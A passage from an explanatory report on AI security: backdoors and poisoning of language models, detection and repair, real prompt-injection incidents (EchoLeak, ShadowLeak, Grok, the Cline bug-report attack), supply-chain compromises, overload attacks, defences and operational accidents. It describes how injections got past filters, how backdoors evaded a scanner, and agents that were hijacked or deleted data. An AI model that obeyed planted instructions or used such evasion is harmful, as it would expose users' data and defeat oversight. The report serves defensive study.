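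A customer can still try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making the supplier prove that it ran the training correctly, using random numbers it did not choose, but this adds a lot of computing and does not help a customer who is also paying for the supplier's expertise. Adding random noise to each application could destroy the secret signal if the customer knows roughly how large the signal is. The most obvious remedy is some further training on clean data, but they show that the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

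### Poison in the training data

The dishonest company in the bank example controls the whole training process, but most outsiders can influence a model's training only by publishing material on the web and hoping that developers collect it. This is data poisoning, and for years researchers measured it as a share of the training data. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the data, larger models would be safer, because few people could produce that much text.

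Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

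Each poisoned document contained normal text followed by a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of 50 already meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training in models of every size tested, but 100 documents were not enough for the attack to work.

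For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. If an attacker had to control 0.1% of the training data, as previously assumed, they would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could write 250 web pages in a few weeks.

However, gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It adds that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their pages into a developer's dataset, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer.

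The same paper does contain some evidence about harmful behaviour, from a different stage of training. The researchers took a finished 8-billion-parameter model and trained it further to refuse dangerous requests unless they came with a trigger. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. An attacker would need access to the data for this later stage, which developers usually keep private.

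A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmful behaviour could survive the whole training process. The researchers poisoned only the initial web text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn the models into agents. When the trigger was present, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued a command that would download and run the attacker's software at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did so on only 13.1%. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they scored as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests.

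The attack in that experiment needed far more material, about 500,000 short poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the text. When the team cut this to 2,500 documents, the command appeared for only 1.4% of requests. That result comes from a single training run with a trigger that had worked much less well in the main experiment. Nobody has published how few documents the more effective trigger needs. The two studies suggest that a stranger could probably make a model misbehave with a few hundred pages, but that controlling an agent's actions takes more poison, or at least a better design. Neither study covers the largest commercial models.

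Poisoning also has a weakness that the bank's dishonest supplier avoids. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that a poisoner has to use examples to teach the model the rule that separates inputs with the trigger from those without it. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can therefore learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too complicated for anyone to learn from examples, the model will not learn it either, and the backdoor will not work.

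Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this argument. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, but neither did better than chance when it depended on a hard cryptographic problem. This does not conflict with the 2022 theorems, because they involve a dishonest company that tampers with the random numbers used in training. A poisoner cannot reach those numbers. Kaneko concedes that the defender may have trouble getting the examples. An attacker who has used a backdoor once leaves one example, which the victim may not recognise.

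### Diagnosis and repair

A wrongly approved loan, like the hospital's wrong dose, can have several causes, such as an instruction hidden in the application or a backdoor in the model. The bank's records contain only the application and the approval, with nothing about how the model got from one to the other.

An investigator of ordinary software would compare the program with the official release and read the parts that differ. Comparing a model's weights with the official release shows whether someone has replaced the file, but not whether it already contained a backdoor when the developer released it. Running the application again may not resolve this either, because many systems choose at random among the likely next tokens and can give different answers to the same question.

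Finding an input that reliably makes a model misbehave is also weak evidence that someone planted a backdoor. Microsoft (2026), in announcing a tool that scans models for backdoors, warns that harmless faults in building a model can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, found something similar in a collection of about 800 models that they had deliberately backdoored. One model was supposed to call harmful messages safe when a trigger was present, but 97% of randomly chosen tokens had the same effect, so even finding the real trigger would not show that someone had planted it.

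Developers may be unable to repair a model even after they correctly diagnose the problem. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can change it, test the program and send the new version to every customer. No single weight contains a backdoor the way a line of code contains a bug. Khilar found a way to read part of a trigger from some of a model's weights, but resetting those weights to their original values did not remove the backdoor, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched languages when a prompt contained a trigger. It reports that some internal signals identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other signals did suppress it.

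Cutting out parts of a model to disable a backdoor gives mixed results. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, which relate one part of a text to another. This cut the success rate of a backdoor that stopped models from refusing harmful requests from about 21% to about 10%, but the models' scores on a general knowledge test also fell by about a quarter. Another backdoor, which made answers negative, worked more often after 90% of the parts or weights were removed, even though the models then scored no better than guessing on the knowledge test.

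The most reliable repair is to remove the poisoned documents and retrain the model, but the victim must know which documents to remove and pay for training twice. Most victims will instead try to contain the problem by blocking known triggers, restricting the model's tools, or going back to an older model that wasn't trained on the poisoned documents.

These difficulties are common enough that *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) advises organisations to treat some weaknesses as permanent. The RAND study divides a generative AI system into its components and identifies 31 classes of vulnerability. Most come from the data and the learning process instead of a mistake in the code, as an ordinary software flaw would. Many can be only partly patched, and they can persist from one version of a model to the next.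 The study ranks training data as the greatest overall risk because one poisoned source can affect every system built on the model.

Alhajjar and colleagues also find that existing tools often miss attacks on these weaknesses. They recommend recording where data came from, keeping better logs, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and repeating each test attack many times to allow for random variation in the answers. They acknowledge that traditional computing also has some permanent weaknesses, which engineers have learned to build around.

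### Why opacity also hinders attackers

Attackers cannot interpret a model's weights any better than defenders can, and most do not have the weights. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), another RAND study, examined attacks meant to hide objects from the US military's AI systems and judged many infeasible because the attacker would have to know too much about the system. Smith and Ingram likewise think ordinary hacking of an AI system is often more practical than a mathematical attack on its model. The October 2026 break-ins at AI companies fit this view, since the intruders were searching for stored keys.

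Poisoners also have to publish their material long before they can see whether it worked, and they have little control over exactly what the model learns. Microsoft found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, and in some models a single token of it is enough. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to misbehave in response to various ways of naming Joe Biden, and it also misbehaved in response to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. A backdoor that reacts to the wrong words is more likely to be discovered.

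Defenders can examine the training data and the finished model after the attacker has made all of their choices. Anthropic therefore describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored". Developers also have logs of what users asked and what the model did. But most business users rent access to a model, so they have neither the weights nor the training data and depend on the developer to examine them.

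The argument is strongest for attacks that require precise knowledge of a model. It is much weaker for prompt injection, where the attacker writes plain sentences, can test them on a public chatbot and does not need to know why one works. The poisoners in the experiment by Hu and colleagues also had no information about the model's design or its later training.

### Searching for backdoors

During 2026 researchers made progress in finding backdoors, mostly in small models with simple triggers. Microsoft's scanner relies on models memorising some of their training data. Given the right opening, a backdoored model tends to repeat fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and tests them for two signs of a trigger. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and it makes the answer unusually predictable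 because the model has only one response to it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But 13 models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one in four chance of passing that test. Even a low false alarm rate matters when scanning a public library of models. If 10 out of 10,000 models contained a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest, it would produce about 100 false alarms and 9 correct ones.

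The method depends on the model repeating its poisoned training data, which it may not do if the trigger is a subject or a tone instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

Other methods use different information. Hughes and colleagues test thousands of tokens individually and rank them by how often they cause the unwanted behaviour. Khilar compares the weights of a suspect model with those of the model it came from, and looks for tokens to which the suspect model has become unusually sensitive. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) deals with poison that has no trigger phrase and affects a whole task, for example by making a model insert a certain name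 into every poem. The method finds the tasks on which a model's predictions changed most during its latest training, then searches its answers for recurring words that the original model never used.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | 36 of 41 poisoned models found | Works best when the trigger always produces the same output |
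| Token ranking, Hughes and colleagues | The model and a suspicion of what it does wrong | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests | The researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates |
| Weight comparison, Khilar | The weights, the original model and about five clean variants | Part of the trigger found in 14 of 14 ordinary cases | Small models, and an attacker who knows the method can evade it |
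| Task comparison, Sun and colleagues | Answers and word probabilities from both models | Detection rose with the strength of the attack, with few false alarms | The poisoned task must be on the auditor's list |

Khilar also tried to evade detection by training backdoored models to keep the telltale measurement low. This reduced detection to zero in the few models tested, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Attackers can try the same against any published scanner, so a good result against attackers who did not know about the scanner is weak evidence that it will catch those who do.

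A defender who can detect when a backdoored model starts to misbehave may not need to know the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple detectors used a model's internal signals to identify such moments almost perfectly. Researchers had planted the backdoors for these experiments, and it is not yet known how well the detectors would work on backdoors planted by real attackers.

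Agents can also be checked without looking inside the model. Whatever the trigger, a hijacked agent must eventually run a command or call a tool, and Hu and colleagues recommend screening such actions before they take effect. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden tool calls, points out that some of these checks need neither the weights nor the training data, so even a customer who only rents the model can use them. Such checks offer little protection when the harm is in the answer itself, such as a refused loan or a slanted description of a rival's product.

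## How have attackers taken over or disrupted AI systems in use?

Attackers have taken over AI systems by hiding instructions in text that a model reads, tampering with packages that developers install, and exploiting flaws in the software around the model. Others have tried to overload an AI service. Hidden instructions work only because of how language models process text, but most of the other methods would work just as well against online services that don't use AI.

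### One email to Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found a way to steal a firm's confidential data by emailing one of its employees. The attack targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search its user's mail and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack got past three separate defences.

The email was worded like an ordinary business message to a human reader, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let it through. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with other material. The model then followed the email's instructions, picking out sensitive details and putting them in the web address of an image it added to its answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites but missed those written in a less common way.

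The employee's software tried to load the image automatically. A browser rule blocked images from unknown sites, so the researchers routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that the rule allowed and that would fetch any address. The stolen text then appeared in the researchers' server log, and the employee saw at most a broken image.

EchoLeak relied on prompt injection and two ordinary web flaws, an incomplete link filter and an overly permissive Teams service. Fixing either flaw would have stopped the data from leaving automatically. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published the details in June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The attack was demonstrated against a real product,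 but Microsoft knew of no customer who had been attacked this way.

The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' computers could have missed the theft. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

Researchers were still finding such flaws a year later. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes how Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa attacked the Grok assistant. Utevsky encrypted malicious instructions and put them on a web page along with the key. To a filter scanning the page, the instructions were meaningless characters, but Grok decrypted them while summarising the page and followed them. Grok's developer had learned of the flaw in June, and the assistant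 was still leaking data when the story appeared in August.

Criminals have also started to write phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found such emails.

### A bug report to Cline

In February 2026 a prompt injection led to an unauthorised release of Cline, a coding agent that developers install on their own machines. The release reached thousands of computers. In December 2025 Cline's makers had set up an assistant, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the bug reports that anyone can file on the code-hosting site GitHub. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the assistant could run shell commands, so it could do almost anything on the temporary machine where it worked.

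An attacker could therefore use the title of a bug report to tell the model to run a command. The temporary machine had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a cache of temporary files with the nightly job that built new releases. GitHub deletes cached files once the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes, so the attacker could flood it until the genuine files were deleted, then replace them with doctored ones. When the nightly job loaded them, the attacker's code would run on a machine that held the keys for publishing Cline.

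The researcher Adnan Khan reported this weakness to Cline on 1 January and got no response. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the theft to a bug report filed on 28 January by someone who had apparently copied Khan's tests from a public page. Khan disclosed the weakness publicly on 9 February. Cline removed the assistant within 30 minutes, but when it replaced its publishing keys, it deleted the wrong one and left a stolen one active.

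On 17 February someone used that key to publish an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a different AI agent. The altered version remained available for about eight hours and, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. Cline then revoked the key and published a clean version. OpenClaw is legitimate software, but anyone with the key could have published malware instead. Bargury thinks the culprit was probably a bug hunter making a point.

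### Hidden instructions on the public web

Two large searches suggest that planted instructions are rare on the web and mostly crude. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for about 4,000 known phrases and checked the matches. It confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. The sites' own operators had written four-fifths of the injections, often to keep AI systems from copying their content or to detect automated visitors. A search for known phrases misses more carefully worded injections, like the one in the EchoLeak email.

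Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026. Malicious injections had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but most looked like experiments or pranks. Some pages contained instructions for the reader's AI assistant to delete every file on the computer, though Google thought these were unlikely to work. Google found few attempts to steal data and no significant use of the better techniques that researchers had already published.

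Established companies have also used prompt injection. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been prompting visiting AI agents to share local data and their operating instructions. The company called this an anti-abuse measure and said in December 2026 that it would stop. An agent's owner would have had trouble telling these prompts from an attack.

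### The LiteLLM package

Developers build AI systems largely from packages, pieces of ready-made code downloaded from public libraries. The LiteLLM package lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of it to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main library for Python.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, believe the break-in started when attackers tampered with Trivy, a program that scans code for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's automated release process downloaded the newest Trivy each time instead of a fixed version. It also ran every step in one shared environment, with the keys for publishing LiteLLM stored as environment variables, so the compromised scanner could read them.

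The malicious versions searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Willison (2026) explains that installing one of these versions was enough to run the malicious code, even if no program used LiteLLM. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* attributes the discovery to a bug that made the malware keep starting copies of itself until the computer crashed. Without the bug, the malware might have gone on collecting passwords for much longer.

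Published figures for the attack differ. LiteLLM says the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from the first upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. Willison cites an independent count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The download totals differ mostly because they cover different periods, as the rates are fairly close, at about 780 and 1,020 a minute. Neither total shows how many victims there were, because automated systems may download the same package many times a day.

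PyPI removed the malicious versions the same day. LiteLLM replaced its keys, hired the security company Mandiant to investigate and released a clean version on 30 March. Uninstalling a malicious version was not enough, so LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) advised anyone who had installed one to treat every password and key on the machine as stolen. The attackers chose a package installed on machines that held many AI keys, and did not exploit any property of a language model.

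Model files can carry malware in the same way, because some popular formats can include code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Smith and Ingram note that more than 100 malicious models were found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, and that others were still turning up a year later. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts 16,977 vulnerable models, referenced 21,000 times in more than 5,000 code repositories. Developers frequently loaded these models without checking where they came from, and some had switched off the safeguards. These figures measure exposure, since a vulnerable file does no harm until someone exploits it.

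Malicious code in a model file differs from a backdoor in the weights because the code attacks the computer regardless of what the model answers. Attackers have used malicious code in model files, but perhaps not yet backdoors in weights. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, a classification of AI threats by the security company Sophos, reports no evidence of anyone poisoning a language model outside research. It also warns that coding agents install packages within moments of their release, with no human reading the changelog.

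### Flaws in the software that runs models

LiteLLM also makes a gateway, a program that companies run to manage their staff's access to AI models. It keeps the keys for each provider in a database. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that attackers exploited a flaw in this gateway within 36 hours and targeted the databases that held the keys. Operators had only that long to install an update to fix the flaw.

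Clusters of GPUs have been open to even simpler attacks. Ray is a widely used program that divides AI work among many machines. In March 2024 the security company Oligo described a campaign it called ShadowRay against Ray clusters that their operators had left reachable from the internet. Ray accepted jobs without a password from anyone who could reach its control panel. Intruders used the machines to mine cryptocurrency and collected the credentials stored on them. Ray's developer, Anyscale, disputed that the lack of a password was a flaw, since it had designed Ray for private networks. Operators therefore had to protect their clusters by blocking outside access.

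Some flaws combine a model's behaviour with an old programming mistake. LangChain, a toolkit for connecting models to other software, had a component for solving arithmetic problems. As Smith and Ingram explain, it ran the model's output as a Python program, so anyone who could influence the model's answer could run code on the server. Programmers have known for decades not to run text from an untrusted source, but whoever wrote this component treated the model as trusted.

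### Overload

The simplest way to disrupt an AI service is to send it more requests than it can handle. In November 2023, ChatGPT had intermittent outages. OpenAI attributed them to abnormal traffic that looked like a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a service with requests at once. A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility. Websites of every kind face these attacks, and the usual defense is to detect and block the traffic before it reaches the service.

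Language models also allow a quieter attack, because some requests cost far more than others. A model produces its answer one token at a time, so a longer answer occupies the hardware for longer. Suppose that a service can produce 50,000 tokens a second. If a typical answer has 500 tokens, the service can handle

50,000 / 500 = 100 requests per second.

If an AI system can generate 50,000 tokens per second, an attacker whose requests each produce 20,000 tokens can use up its entire capacity with 2.5 requests per second. A defence that counts only requests would be unlikely to detect this attack.

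Attackers can disrupt an AI system without sending it requests themselves. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid difficult puzzles in documents that a reasoning model would read while answering someone else's question. The model worked on the puzzles first, which increased its reasoning by up to 46 times in one test. Its answers remained correct, so the user would notice only a delay, while the operator would receive a larger bill.

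Simpler versions already exist on the web. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,018 sites with an instruction to repeat a fixed phrase without end. Google found a page designed to lure AI readers to a second page, whose text never finished loading. These pages may be meant only to keep automated visitors away, and none is known to have brought down a service. Operators can limit the damage by capping the length of an answer, the time spent reading a page and the number of tokens each customer can use.

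### Is AI security mostly ordinary security?

Sceptics argue that most attacks on AI systems are familiar attacks on new targets. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a comment that the vulnerability is in the AI system and not in the model. The cases above give this view a good deal of support:

| Case | What relied on the model | What relied on an ordinary weakness | Known harm |
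|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Copilot followed instructions in an email | Incomplete link filter, Teams service that fetched any address | None, as researchers found it |
| Cline, February 2026 | Claude followed instructions in a bug report | Shell access, shared cache, stolen key left active | About 4,000 downloads of an altered package |
| LiteLLM package, March 2026 | Nothing | Unpinned scanner, exposed publishing keys | Secrets exposed on an unknown number of machines |
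| LiteLLM gateway, 2026 | Nothing | Software flaw | Attackers sought stored keys |
| Ray clusters, from 2023 | Nothing | Control panel without a password | Stolen computing time and credentials |
| ChatGPT, November 2023 | Nothing | Limited capacity | Intermittent outages |
| Endless-output pages, 2025–26 | Long answers cost more to produce | Missing limits on length and time | None known |

In the best count available, prompt injection makes up a much larger share of researchers' demonstrations than of real attacks on AI agents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 199 incidents involving agents. Researchers demonstrated 89 of them, and 76 of those (85%) were prompt injections. Another 72 happened in the wild, but 62 of those involved no attacker. Of the ten real attacks, two were prompt injections.

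Ten is a very small number, and two more cases would have doubled the share. The researchers also judged the causes themselves, based on summaries of each incident. One of them checked 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with every label, but if one label in ten were wrong, a sample of 30 would still contain no wrong labels about 4% of the time. Errors at that rate would not eliminate the large difference between demonstrations and real incidents.

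The count is better evidence for the sceptics' description of the past than for a forecast. Attackers choose the easiest method that works, and stolen keys have been easy to get. If companies protect their keys better, attackers will have more reason to use prompt injection, especially as agents gain more permissions. Google expects such attacks to grow in number and sophistication. Check Point's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports that detections of long malicious prompts rose fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts the company observed, which may be the start of this growth. However, Check Point sells protection against such prompts, and a detection does not mean that the attack succeeded.

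Ordinary engineering can often contain even attacks that exploit the model. Cline's developers could not have made Claude immune to planted instructions, but they could have denied it shell access. The sceptics' claim is therefore strongest as advice about where to spend money first.

### What the record leaves out

Prompt injections may be undercounted because they leave little evidence. ShadowLeak would not have appeared in the victim's own logs, and EchoLeak would have looked like a broken image. Victims who notice an attack may not be required to tell anyone. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that there is no standard for reporting security incidents that involve agents. An investigator would need records of what the agent had in its memory and which tools it called, which a company cannot supply if it did not keep them at the time.

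Other figures are too high, or count software flaws rather than attacks. Untrusted instructions cause 41% of all 199 incidents in the agent catalogue, but that share is inflated because the total includes so many researchers' demonstrations. The 2026 ranking of risks by OWASP, a software security non-profit, has been compared with a collection of 7,714 "incidents", but *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) shows that 6,297 of the 6,639 usable entries came from databases of software flaws. TrendAI's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 6,086 AI-related vulnerabilities and rates about half of those with a severity score as high or critical. Many of these flaws may never have been used against anyone.

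Surveys produce the most alarming numbers. *aiAuthZ* (2026) cites one in which 88% of organisations had experienced a "confirmed or suspected" security incident with an AI agent in the past year. Because that figure combines confirmed and suspected incidents, it doesn't show how many were real. Sophos similarly criticises statistics that put a phishing email written by a chatbot in the same category as a coding agent that installs a compromised package.

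### How well do the defences work?

The best defences against compromised packages take little effort. A developer can pin a dependency, which means naming the exact version to install, and use a lock file that also records a digital fingerprint of each package. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and so fetched the newest version. The March attack did not affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway with pinned dependencies. Of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% specified it in a way that allowed the malicious versions.

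A cooldown is a rule that makes the installer ignore any version released in the last few days. PyPI quarantined the malicious versions of LiteLLM after 2 hours 32 minutes and those of telnyx, another package attacked in the same campaign, after 3 hours 42 minutes. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both, but it would also have delayed the fix for the LiteLLM gateway flaw, which attackers exploited within 36 hours. PyPI therefore recommends letting security updates through immediately. Cooldowns don't protect against a supplier who waits before adding malicious code. According to *aiAuthZ*, the publisher of a tool called postmark-mcp released 15 clean versions before adding code that stole emails.

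Isolation limits what an attacker can reach after getting in. LiteLLM now plans to run its tests, security scans and releases in separate environments, so that an attacker who compromised a scanner could not get the publishing keys from it. It is also replacing permanent keys with ones that expire quickly. If Cline had done the same, the key stolen in January would have expired by February.

Filtering and better training reduce prompt injection but leave a determined attacker with a good chance of success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if it caused a harmful action and hid it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the weakest. If every attempt were independent, someone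 who made 200 attempts on the most resistant model would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, about the same as with ten attempts on the weakest. Contestants could see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually cannot. A model's family and training affected its resistance more than its general ability did, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

The format in which a model receives a web page also affects how often it obeys instructions planted there. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing such instructions. When the pages were reduced to plain text, some smaller models obeyed up to 8% of the time. When the pages kept their original structure, which shows whether a sentence comes from a heading or a hidden comment, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

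Such results can make a defence look stronger than it is if the attacker does not adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods tailored to each. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whose developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

Designers can instead follow the NCSC's advice and limit what a hijacked model can do. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) divide an agent's work between two models. One model reads the user's request and writes a plan, but is never given emails or web pages. The other reads those but cannot use tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any action that breaks the rules, such as sending a private file to an address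 found in a stranger's email.

The resulting agent completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The guarantees cover the agent's actions but not the content of its answers, so a planted sentence could still distort the summary of an email.

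## How do accidents happen in running AI systems?

Most recorded failures of AI agents outside research involve no attacker, as the catalogue of 199 agent incidents indicated. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents and found 188 in which an agent harmed an organisation with no outsider involved. It also lists 65 cases in which an agent deleted something. The counts are rough, because a language model did the first sorting and the published categories add up to 218 cases instead of 188.

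Agents are the newest source of accidents, but people also cause them by leaving databases open, publishing the wrong files and installing faulty software on the servers that run a model.

### A database without a password

In January 2025, as the R1 model was making DeepSeek famous, researchers at Wiz examined the company's systems that were connected to the internet. They found about 30 web addresses, most of them harmless, such as the chatbot and a status page. Two of the addresses also accepted connections through ports (numbered entrances to a machine) that websites don't normally use. Within minutes of starting their search, the researchers found that these ports led to a database with no password.

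The database held more than a million log entries, which software records so that engineers can trace faults. The entries went back to 6 January and included users' chats and API keys in plain text. A visitor could run any command from a web browser, so an intruder could have read, altered or deleted the records. With some settings, an intruder could also have copied other files from the server. Wiz only listed the tables before telling DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database to outsiders.

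Users would not have noticed anything, because the chatbot worked as well as before. Wiz's account doesn't establish how long the database had been open or whether anyone else had found it first.

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, when it released version 2.1.88 through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), the package included a source map by mistake. Developers usually compress a program before release, which makes it hard to read. A source map links the compressed code to the original so that engineers can find bugs, and it can contain the whole original. The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the file and posted about it on X. Within hours, other people had copied the code to GitHub, more than 512,000 lines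 according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic withdrew the release but could not remove the copies.

Anthropic called the release "a packaging issue caused by human error" and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Halamish and Tokarev instead blame "an agent acting faster than anyone could catch it", but they give no evidence that an agent prepared the release.

"Human error" doesn't explain much either. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* reports that a similar exposure in 2025 had been fixed before the problem came back. Fortune (2026) reported that days before the March release, Anthropic had also left nearly 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model. Anyone can forget a setting, but after the first leak, a few lines of code would have been enough to automatically reject any package containing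 a source map.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, some Claude users got worse answers because of faults in the software and servers that ran the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the causes in unusual detail.

The first bug sent requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for an upcoming version that would accept much longer texts. A routine change to the load balancer on 29 August increased the number, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the incident.

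A small share of requests can affect many users because each user sends many. At the original rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 requests would have had a

1 − 0.992^45 ≈ 30%

chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, if each request were independent. They were not independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some people therefore got one poor answer after another while their colleagues saw nothing wrong.

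Another bug came from a bad setting that Anthropic installed on 25 August on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. The bug sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A person who asked a question in English might get an answer with a Thai greeting in the middle, and some of the code the model wrote contained obvious errors.

The last bug was the hardest to find. Claude's models are spread over many chips, which combine their rankings of the most likely next tokens before the server picks one. In December 2024 Anthropic had discovered that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could produce different top-ranked tokens. Engineers added a workaround.

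On 26 August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the top candidates. Without the workaround, this method sometimes returned completely wrong candidates, though only for certain models and batch sizes. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and switching on a debugging tool could change the result.

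Anthropic checked for this kind of problem by running benchmarks on new software and trying releases on a small group first. But Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the tests did not capture what users were complaining about. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The bugs produced different symptoms on different machines, which made the complaints look like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's change to the load balancer.

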